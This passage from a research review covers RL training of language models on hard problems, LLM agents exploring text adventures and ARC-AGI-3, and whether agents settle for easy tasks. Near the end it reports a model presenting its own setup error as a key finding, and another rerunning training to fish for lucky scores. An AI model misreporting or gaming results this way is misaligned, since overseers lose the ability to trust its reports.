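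They then replaced half of the training problems with a version that had five branches and paths of five nodes. With no change to the algorithm, the model learned the hard version too. Other easy problems didn't help. When the easy version had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the hard version before answering. When its paths had only two nodes, the model learned to look up a single connection and never to turn back from a wrong branch. In both cases, it learned to solve the easy problems but none of the hard ones.

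A mixture of all four versions worked as well. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available difficulty level, because it is hard to tell in advance which one will teach the right skill.

### What could reconcile the two results

The results conflict less than they appear to because the comparisons had different baselines. On the hard network, training without easier problems gave a success rate of zero, so adding them could not lower it. On the hard mathematics problems, training without easier ones gave 13.6%, which left room for a decline. Both models that Qu and colleagues trained on mixtures without guidance still did better on the hard problems than the original model.

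The tasks also differ in how much their easy and hard problems have in common. The same procedure solves every star-shaped network: follow a branch to its end, and if it is the wrong one, go back and try the next. A model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on networks with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard networks. Mathematics problems often need quite different ideas. Qu and colleagues selected their easy problems by success rate, not by whether they taught anything that the hard ones required. In this respect, their easy problems may have been more like the networks with two branches.

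A third difference may be the size of the steps between levels. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied tasks in which a model has to combine many simple operations. They prove that a model trained on a mixture of problem lengths progresses steadily from short problems to long ones if each level is only moderately longer than the last. With larger gaps, learning plateaus for a long time before each advance. In multiplication experiments, models learned longer numbers one after another when the training problems covered a gradual range of digits, but when there were large gaps, progress on the longer numbers took a long time to begin and sometimes never did.

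This theory explains the network results better than the mathematics results. It assumes that the model already knows each operation and only needs to learn how to combine them, so it can't predict what happens when a hard problem requires an idea that no easier problem contains.

Later work on mathematics supports Qu and colleagues. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems or the full set, then measured the share of test problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. On three test sets, training on the full set lowered this share by 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, while training on hard problems alone changed it by between −0.9 and +1.1 points.

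These changes are small, but the set of problems the model could solve changed more. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved more and more test problems on which the original model had never succeeded, while it gradually forgot easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues excluded problems that remained unsolved after training, so their hard problems were ones that the model could learn. Their results suggest that concentrating on such problems can work, but that the model will probably lose some easier skills.

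A clearer test would keep the number of attempts at the hard problems constant and vary only how closely the easier problems resemble the hard ones and how large the steps between levels are.

### Giving rare successes more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which changes how much each problem influences training. It divides the advantage by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. When one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 / 0.125 = 7. The table shows the total advantage of the correct rollouts in a group of eight.

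| Correct rollouts | No division | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost never solves. MaxRL gives more weight to rarer successes, but this weight drops from 7 to 0 when the number of successes falls from one to zero.

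The reason lies in the objective. Ordinary training raises the success rate p, averaged over problems. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective when a model learns from correct examples, raises log p instead. This multiplies the influence of each problem by 1/p, so a problem with a success rate of 1% counts 100 times as much as it does in ordinary training. MaxRL approximates this factor with

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p,

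where T depends on the number of rollouts in the group. For p = 0.01 and T = 16, the factor is 14.9, and it can never exceed T.

The direction that raises log p fastest, where p is the model's success rate on a problem, is the average of ∇log π over successful rollouts only. Without a success there is nothing to average, so the algorithm makes no update. The theoretical weight for a problem grows without limit as p approaches zero, but it has no effect until the model finds a solution. In one maze-navigation experiment, the model first needed a short period of training on correct examples so that its success rate would not start at zero.

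MaxRL is still useful for problems just above that limit. In the maze experiment, it did better with 4 rollouts per maze than ordinary training without division did with 128. In mathematics, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters solved a larger share of their training problems at least once with MaxRL than with GRPO. MaxRL can therefore indirectly reduce the number of unsolved problems, if skills learned from rarely solved problems carry over to the unsolved ones.

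### Other ways to a first success

Papers from later in 2026 mostly accept that a model learns nothing from a group of failures, and look for ways to produce a success. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) confirms that GRPO brings little or no improvement on problems the model has failed 64 times. It rewrites these problems in easier formats, such as multiple choice, and finds that the gains from training on them carry over to the originals. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the solution prefix during training to keep the problem at a useful difficulty. With ordinary GRPO, improvement levelled off once the model had learned the problems it could already partly solve.

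Researchers disagree about whether such help makes a model dependent on it. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained from solution prefixes may be unable to get that far alone. In its method, a second model that has seen the solution narrows down the choices for each next word, and the model in training chooses among them according to its own probabilities. The method is used only when all eight rollouts in a group have failed, and it replaces one of them with the guided solution if that solution is correct. This gave up to 80% of the failed groups one correct solution.

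Dependence is a reasonable worry, since the instruction not to repeat the guidance caused it in *POPE*. But Setlur and colleagues found that training on prefixed problems alone improved performance without prefixes, so dependence isn't inevitable. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints for problems on which every attempt has failed. To limit dependence, it scores each hint partly on whether the resulting success is likely to carry over to the problem without the hint.

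A small amount of outside help may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or not quite solve. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then continued with GRPO. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. If most of the training problems were still unsolved, they included easier ones, because training on the hardest alone would have produced too many groups of attempts without a success.

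Another approach is to have a judge score the steps of failed solutions, as RetroAgent does with subtasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows that such scores can distinguish nearly correct attempts from hopeless ones when the answer alone can't. But in training on 1,758 problems that the model solved at most three times in eight, rewards from a judge without a reference solution worked less well than rewards from checking the answers, although the two had worked equally well on the full set of problems.

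## Language-model agents in games without instructions

A language model can also explore a game without being trained on it. Because its parameters stay fixed, practice in one part of the game can't overwrite skills from another, as it can in an Atari agent. But the agent loses information about earlier moves once it drops out of the context window, the text the model can read at one time, unless it is saved in files the agent can look up. Researchers have tested such agents in text adventures, where they added an archive of saved states, and in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without stated rules or goals. In both, some agents got much further when they could return to earlier discoveries or remember them.

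### A language model that picks the saved state

Go-Explore selects archived states with a formula and explores from them with random actions. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, gave both jobs to GPT-4. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model reads a numbered list of archived states and picks the one most likely to lead to a solution or to more new states. The simulator then reloads that state.
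2. The model chooses a short series of actions from there. The prompt shows which actions it has already tried in each state.
3. The model decides which of the new states are interesting enough to keep. In larger games, the algorithm first archives everything and then asks the model what to delete.

The designers therefore don't have to define cells or decide in advance that keys matter.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24, on BabyAI, and on three text adventures from the TextWorld collection. The comparison agents used the same model and had the same number of steps. One, ReAct, writes out its reasoning before each action. Another, Reflexion, also reviews its previous attempt before starting the next.

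In the text adventure Coin Collector, only Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin. It searched the maze almost systematically, returning to rooms with unexplored exits and deleting rooms from its archive once it had tried all their exits. In a cooking game, it succeeded in 92% of runs, 36 percentage points more than ReAct. On the hardest BabyAI task, it succeeded in 84% of runs, also 36 points more than the next-best agent.

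Reflexion keeps a memory of earlier attempts, but it did no better than ReAct in any of the text adventures. Lu and colleagues suspect that the record of a long first attempt was too long for the model to use well. Their own method keeps the record short by deleting states.

### What returning contributes

A stronger model can't explain these gains, because all the agents used the same one. In the Game of 24, the weaker Llama-3 400B solved 98% of the puzzles with the archive, while GPT-4 solved at most 83% without it. But the method differs from ReAct in several ways at once, so Lu and colleagues removed its parts one at a time:

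| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of archived state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| No deletion of uninteresting states | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| No list of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| Random actions after returning | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Returning achieved little when the agent then acted at random. The original Go-Explore can rely on random actions because it takes millions or billions of steps, but the BabyAI agents had only 250.

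None of these versions removes the return to an earlier state, so the closest test is to compare the version that returns to a random archived state with the best agent that has no archive. On the BabyAI task, both succeeded in 48% of runs. In the cooking game, the random-return version succeeded in 76% of runs and the agent without an archive in 56%, a difference of five runs out of 25, which could be chance. Returning to a random earlier state therefore seems to have helped little, and most of the benefit came from choosing the state well.

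### Going back to where good attempts fail

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) makes a similar comparison on ten text adventures from the Jericho collection, including Zork. Its version of Intelligent Go-Explore explores in the same way as its ReAct agent, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of returning to earlier states.

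They also developed GLoW, a method that keeps the five highest-scoring attempts in full. The language model reads them, lists the key states and gives each state two values. One is the highest score any attempt reached after passing through that state. The other is the model's estimate of what the agent could still achieve from there if it overcame the current obstacle. This estimate is high where several good attempts got stuck.

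In Zork, for example, an agent may reach the cellar but fail to get past a troll because it has no sword. A count-based bonus for the cellar would shrink with every visit, and a learning-progress score would stay at zero as long as every attempt failed. GLoW treats the repeated failures as a reason to return to the cellar, which an agent needs to do when a subgoal is hard but necessary.

GLoW returns to a state by replaying the stored actions. From there, it makes three attempts of up to 50 moves each and compares them to work out which actions helped. In the Zork example, this comparison can show that taking the sword is useful even though it earns no immediate reward.

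All the language-model agents in the table used GPT-4.1-mini and made 1,000 moves. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) shows the model up to ten of its earlier attempts, with their rewards, but starts every attempt from the beginning of the game. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Game | ReAct | ICRL | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 73.0 |
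| Deephome | 11.0 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 73.7 |
| Detective | 113.3 | 233.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 |
| Enchanter | 46.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 |

Intelligent Go-Explore scored higher than ReAct in six of the ten games, the same in two and lower in two. The largest relative gain was in Deephome, where returning to earlier states raised the score more than sixfold, while remembering earlier attempts only doubled it.

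The test rules probably explain part of this gain. ReAct played 20 episodes of 50 moves, each from the beginning, so it could never get more than 50 moves into a game, however good the model was. An agent that returns by replaying earlier moves can start its next 50 moves where the last ones ended. The replayed moves apparently don't count towards the 1,000-move budget, since 20 explorations of 50 moves use all of it. Letting ReAct play longer episodes would show how much of the advantage remains.

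In Zork1 and Ludicorp, returns alone raised scores little or not at all. When Kim and Hwang removed all of GLoW's other additions, its much higher score fell from 73.0 to 51.3 in Zork1 and from 73.7 to 22.0 in Ludicorp. With one attempt per return instead of three, GLoW scored 34.0 in Ludicorp. With five, it had time for as few as three returns, and its scores fell in most games. Scores varied widely between runs, but the Ludicorp results suggest that an agent can return to an obstacle repeatedly and still need a way to learn from its failures there.

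XTX, which uses an intrinsic reward, has the highest score on Zork1, 103.4. It learns to imitate its most promising earlier attempts so that it can return to the places they reached, then explores from there with a curiosity bonus. It needed 800,000 moves, 800 times as many as GLoW.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration

The goals of these text adventures are often clear from the text, and a language model may already know a lot about such games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test designed to remove both advantages. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and has a few keys, sometimes with an undo button or the option to click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

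Each game has several levels in a fixed order, so finishing one level is a necessary subgoal for reaching the next. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Before accepting a game, the Foundation checked that a million random steps didn't solve any level after the first.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. When it says that humans score 100%, it means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

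These testers received $5 for each game they solved, which led a few to rush through the session, often giving up on hard games to try more of the easy ones. The Foundation excluded the rushed sessions.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a actions, its score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and at that point the official test stops it. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

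This measure penalises exploration by trial and error. It also makes a score near zero hard to interpret, because an agent that gave up on a level scores the same as one that would have solved it slightly after the cutoff.

### From below 1% to 100% within a year

When the test came out on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the score of frontier AI at 0.26%, without naming a model. The April version of the technical paper lists four models, with scores from 0.10% for Grok 4.20 to 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The announcement's figure matches neither the best of these scores nor their average, 0.30%. The difference hardly matters, because all these scores are very low. On a test of 55 games with five levels each, an agent would score about 0.5% if it matched the human baseline on the first level of four games and solved nothing else, and about half that if it did so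 in only two games.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The large increases came in summer and autumn. In the table, the standard harness is ARC Prize's own software for running the model, which keeps only the notes in the model's visible replies between moves. The provider's settings also keep the model's hidden reasoning and summarise the history when it gets too long.

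| Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | – |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the best result for each harness. Those two results used different amounts of reasoning. With both harnesses at the highest reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With the provider's settings, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

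The last three rows of the table come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the ARC Prize Foundation's results for the year, released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, which TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported in November.

### Whether lost memory explains the early failures

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes in the harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one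 character per cell, the limit allows at most 42 grids. After a few dozen moves, the agent could no longer see how the game had begun.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history, instead of deleting old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

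OpenAI sells the interface that offers these settings, but ARC Prize also found the effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Both conditions used the same model, so the difference must come from the harness.

OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, but ARC Prize's results for different amounts of reasoning offer a hint about their separate effects. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the provider's settings. If the model had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve in that mode, most of this gain must have come from how the harness handled the history.

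In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting, half its score with reasoning switched off. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, it may do the same thinking privately and lose it after the move. More reasoning raised the standard score to as much as 62.7%, perhaps because the model could work out the game afresh each time or wrote better notes. With the provider's settings, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

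GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually precise. It invented a shorthand for object positions, the rules it had discovered, and its unfinished plans. A list of unfinished plans partly serves as an archive, because it reminds the agent of what it still has to try.

### Memory tools built by outside teams

Other teams had given models better memory before OpenAI did. A harness from Duke University lets the model run code to search its own history. With this harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, compared with zero without it. On another game, it scored zero either way. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, argues from this contrast that a harness built around known games doesn't carry over to others. The results also show that at least one failure at launch was not a limit of the model, while another had some cause that this harness couldn't fix.

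More elaborate tools may not be necessary. PRO-LONG, a simpler design than the specialised ARC-AGI-3 harnesses Schema and WorldModeler, stores the whole history in a log outside the context window and retrieves only the parts the model needs. The developers of the agent software Strands Agents report that PRO-LONG reached similar scores to both harnesses with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). A complete, searchable record therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of Schema's extra components. But this compares two kinds of memory and doesn't show how the same model performs without either.

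Agents with memory tools could also score poorly. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a general agent called OpenClaw scored 5.2% on the public games in May, although it had memory and could run code. Continual Harness, which rewrites its own memory and instructions after reviewing what happened, scored 20.5% in June.

The models' own abilities mattered at least as much as retained reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the non-public games without retained reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with it. Between March and December, the best score in ARC Prize's standard set-up rose from 0.50% to 81.2%, even though models there still had to rely on their own notes. Lost memory explains a large part of the failures in July and most of the remaining gap for GPT-6 Astra. It is much less certain that it explains the near-zero scores in March,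 because nobody has published results for those models on the full test with retained reasoning.

Written records can also work well on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent for the offline competition, where the model has to run on a single graphics processor. The agent tests ideas about a game with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with no learned exploration policy, though Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than one component.

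### How far the comparison with detachment goes

Some of the failures in ARC-AGI-3 may count as detachment, in the broad sense of losing track of promising areas. An agent whose harness deletes its old moves can no longer use what it discovered, and neither can an agent that has lost its way to a frontier. Both do better when something outside the policy stores the discovery.

This isn't detachment in the narrow sense, however, because the cause is different. Frontier models in ARC-AGI-3 receive no reward for novelty, surprise or learning progress, so they have no bonus that could run out. They are simply prompted to win. Their parameters also don't change during the game, so they forget something only when it disappears from their input, and they regain the knowledge as soon as that input is restored.

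The games also present their levels in a fixed order, so an agent stuck on one level can't leave it to explore a new or easier one. It can still neglect an object or an untested idea within the level. Text adventures are closer to the original problem, because an agent that can't get past the troll in Zork can leave and collect points elsewhere.

The agent most similar to an intrinsically motivated one was StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in summer 2025, before the launch. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen and used these predictions to guide its search. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The technical paper describes its strategy as covering as many possibilities as it could in the hope of winning by chance.

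Memory is also unusually valuable in these games because, as ARC Prize points out, their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. A sequence of moves that worked once will work again from the same state, and a rule the agent has confirmed stays true. Go-Explore also benefited from determinism when it searched Atari games without sticky actions. If the environment changed or outcomes depended on luck, an old note could be wrong, and the agent would also have to decide when to retest it.

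Researchers could test directly for the broad kind of detachment by listing the objects and ideas that a model notes as worth trying, then checking whether it still tries them after the notes have dropped out of its context window. If it stops trying them, and resumes when researchers restore the notes, lost memory caused the neglect. Scores for whole games can't show whether a model neglected an idea because it had lost the note or because it rated the idea unpromising.

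## Whether language-model agents settle for easy tasks and first attempts

An agent that chooses its own tasks can leave a hard one for an easier one, which an agent stuck on a hard level in ARC-AGI-3 can't do. When researchers gave a small language model this freedom, it chose trivial tasks and often repeated them. Other small models stopped exploring early. Frontier models explore far more thoroughly, but in open-ended research they still tend to rely on their first attempt. It is less clear whether any of these models avoid tasks because the tasks are hard, since memory, budgets and training habits can produce the same behaviour.

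### An agent that sets its own tasks

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, tools to list, read and write files in a folder. If the user asked for nothing, the agent had to set itself a task. The instructions encouraged curiosity, but the agent received no reward and the model's parameters stayed fixed. Unlike MAGELLAN, the agent had no estimate of its own learning progress. It could carry over to the next run only what it chose to write in a notes file.

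Over many runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that test for square or perfect numbers. It solved these tasks so well that an agent rewarded for learning progress would soon have dropped them all. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the training data and that the model had probably never practised inventing tasks.

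Many of the agent's repeated tasks came from poor notes. It sometimes didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when its instructions were to save each task with the actions it took and the outcome. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent changed its next task to fit, but it didn't save the request and the effect soon disappeared.

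The agent also gave up too early on some vague tasks, but the user set those tasks, so they don't show what the agent would choose for itself. The study covers one small model, reports qualitative observations, and does not measure difficulty. The list of programs would look much the same whether the agent was avoiding harder tasks or just producing the most common exercises it knew.

### What Voyager does with a failed task

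Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023, is an earlier agent that chooses its own tasks. It plays Minecraft using GPT-4, and it sets its curriculum by prompting GPT-4 to propose a novel next task that isn't too hard for the agent's current resources and skills. The prompt includes a description of the agent's surroundings and belongings, along with lists of completed and failed tasks.

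GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task and revises the program when it fails. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task and adds the failed one to a list that the prompt labels "too hard". The curriculum can propose the failed task again later but is not required to.

Moving on from a failed task is often sensible. An agent that fails to mine iron because it has no stone pickaxe should make the pickaxe first and then come back. With a random curriculum instead of the original one, the agent discovered 93% fewer items, which the Voyager paper attributes to the difficulty of attempting tasks out of order. But the agent comes back only if GPT-4 identifies that a task on the "too hard" list has become feasible. Otherwise, Voyager can neglect a necessary subgoal after only four rounds of programming, even though no bonus has run out.

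### Less exploration after training on tasks

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration without any task to complete. They were interested in premature exploitation, which means acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about an unfamiliar environment. They placed models in three text environments that involve household chores, science experiments and crafting, and told them to find out as much as possible within 100 steps. Each environment had a list of checkpoints, such as locations, important objects and possible ways to use them. The score is

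coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints.

An agent that finds 12 of 40 checkpoints has a coverage of 30%. The table shows averages over the three environments. "Task training" means GRPO with a reward only for completing tasks.

| Model | Steps taken | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 9 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 31 | 18.8% |
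| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% |

Task training reduced the coverage of both Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B stopped after a fifth as many steps as before, with more than 90 of its 100 steps unused, so the step limit can't have caused the drop in coverage. A model that has learned to finish tasks quickly may also end an exploration quickly. But the number of steps doesn't fully explain coverage, because GPT-4.1 found far more in fewer steps than the Qwen models did before task training.

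To correct this, Ye and colleagues added exploration to the training. For every five attempts at a task, the model made one attempt at exploring and was rewarded for its coverage. This intrinsic reward doesn't run out like an ordinary novelty bonus, because each exploration starts again with no checkpoints found. But designers have to list in advance what there is to find, much as they had to define Go-Explore's cells.

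With task training alone, Qwen3-4B completed 73.9% of tasks on average. With the mixture, it completed 77.2%, or 79.5% if it could first explore and take notes. Exploring first didn't help the model trained only on tasks, whose success rate fell slightly to 73.5%. Training with rewards only for exploration raised the success rate from 23.4% to 48.7%.

In failed attempts, 63.4% of the actions by the agent trained only on tasks were repeats, and it never recovered from an error. It often stayed at an obstacle and kept trying the same invalid action. When training also included exploration, repeats fell to 24.9% and the recovery rate rose to 20.1%. Repeating an invalid action is a different fault from abandoning a subgoal, although the agent makes no further progress in either case.

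Coverage measures breadth. Every checkpoint counts equally, so in an environment with 40 checkpoints, an agent that misses only the one behind a difficult lock still scores 97.5%. The high score of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, shows that language models can explore thoroughly without a task, but not that they persist when exploration gets hard.

### First attempts in research work

The evidence on newer models comes mainly from research tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI does itself. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded against that standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

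They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could explain why they stopped at the first attempt, since a model that overrates its first result has no apparent reason to improve it. Such a model would stop early on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Instead of raising the limit and trying again, it presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. In general, the models being tested did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

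*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case that looks more like an abandoned subgoal. Models were asked to develop a training technique as good as a recently published one that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper that introduced the published technique in its training data. It began to implement the technique, got negative results in several experiments and dropped it, although that paper had shown that it works. GPT-6 Astra, which also seemed to know the paper, kept part of the technique and got the highest score.

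Fable 5.1 may have dropped the idea because it misjudged the evidence, rather than because the work was hard. A bug in its implementation would have produced negative results even if the idea were sound, and researchers normally drop an idea after several such results.

Two models with no knowledge of the paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The better result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 15% of the original technique's gains after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The random variation acted somewhat like a noisy television, because it could raise scores without any improvement in the method.

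### Where a frontier model outperformed experts

The results look very different in Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out. There are eight machine-learning tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

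multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much compute as the experts.

This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's findings, because the tasks differ. *TasteVal* gives the model a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score for each solution, which it can use to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts in the baseline still had the scores, and four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

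*TasteVal* also doesn't test which problems a model would choose, and choosing problems may be a separate weakness of models. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The multiplier also doesn't measure persistence, because a model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 of its 40 hours gets a multiplier of 2 whether it then keeps improving or stops. Improvement in the last quarter of the budget is better evidence. Only 21% of runs with GPT-5 still improved after 30 hours, compared with 43% of runs with Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution. Newer models therefore seem less likely to settle for a first attempt, at least when they can see their score.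 In the other 57% of Fable 5.1's runs, the agent may not have given up, because it could have kept trying new ideas without finding a better one.

Reusing existing ideas is also weaker evidence of settling than it appears. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final solutions by originality, and none contained a newly invented component. Neither did any of the experts' solutions, of which 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one.

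### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Habits from training would lead a model to choose what is common in the text it learned from, or to do what its later training rewarded. The calculators and prime checkers fit this explanation well. So do the Qwen models that explored less after task training than before it, a comparison that shows the training caused the change.

Missing memory explains many of the repeated tasks in Nachkov and colleagues' study, and part of the failure in ARC-AGI-3. But retaining the full history can also be a problem. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often got stuck at very different scores, and that the gaps persisted even with much more computing. Each run kept producing solutions similar to its earlier ones.

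The remedy was to split the agent into several parallel runs from time to time. Each run kept the files but started with an empty chat history, and after a fixed period the agent continued from the best one. Over 13 tasks, the average score was 66% higher than with a single run and 44% higher than with the best of several independent runs, for the same amount of computing. If these agents had been stuck because they forgot earlier work, clearing the chat should have lowered their scores. But some of the gain probably comes from repeatedly selecting the best run, much as Go-With-Uncertainty continues from its best copy.

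Budget limits can make it reasonable to skip a hard task, but they don't explain why agents stop with most of their steps unused. More effort doesn't always help, either. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents had to discover a hidden rule, which changed without warning, by testing cases they chose themselves. Forcing the agents to test more raised the average number of different cases from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points when earlier evaluation cases stayed visible in the context. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are better at using evidence than at gathering it. The gain from keeping earlier cases visible also supports the memory explanation.

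Their benchmark shows agents settling for an incomplete answer, although it has no hard branch that they could leave for an easier one. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right about 95% of the factors it named but found only 67% of the factors in the rule.

**Avoidance of difficulty** would mean the model chooses a task less often because it expects to fail, even when the task is as familiar as the others and worth the effort. Training could produce this tendency if the model can choose between a hard approach and an easy one that usually earns the same reward. The nearest example above is Fable 5.1's abandoned technique, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case with several plausible causes.

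### An experiment with one hard prerequisite

An experiment could separate these explanations by letting a model choose among tasks whose difficulty researchers have already measured. They would first assign each task to the same model 100 times, without giving it a choice, and record its success rate. The model would then have 60 turns to earn as many points as possible, with one attempt per turn, from:

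- 20 ordinary tasks, which it almost always completes and which are worth 1 point each, once;
- an unlimited supply of trivial variants, worth 0.1 points each;
- one prerequisite, which is worth nothing itself and succeeds in 20% of attempts, but opens 20 more ordinary tasks.

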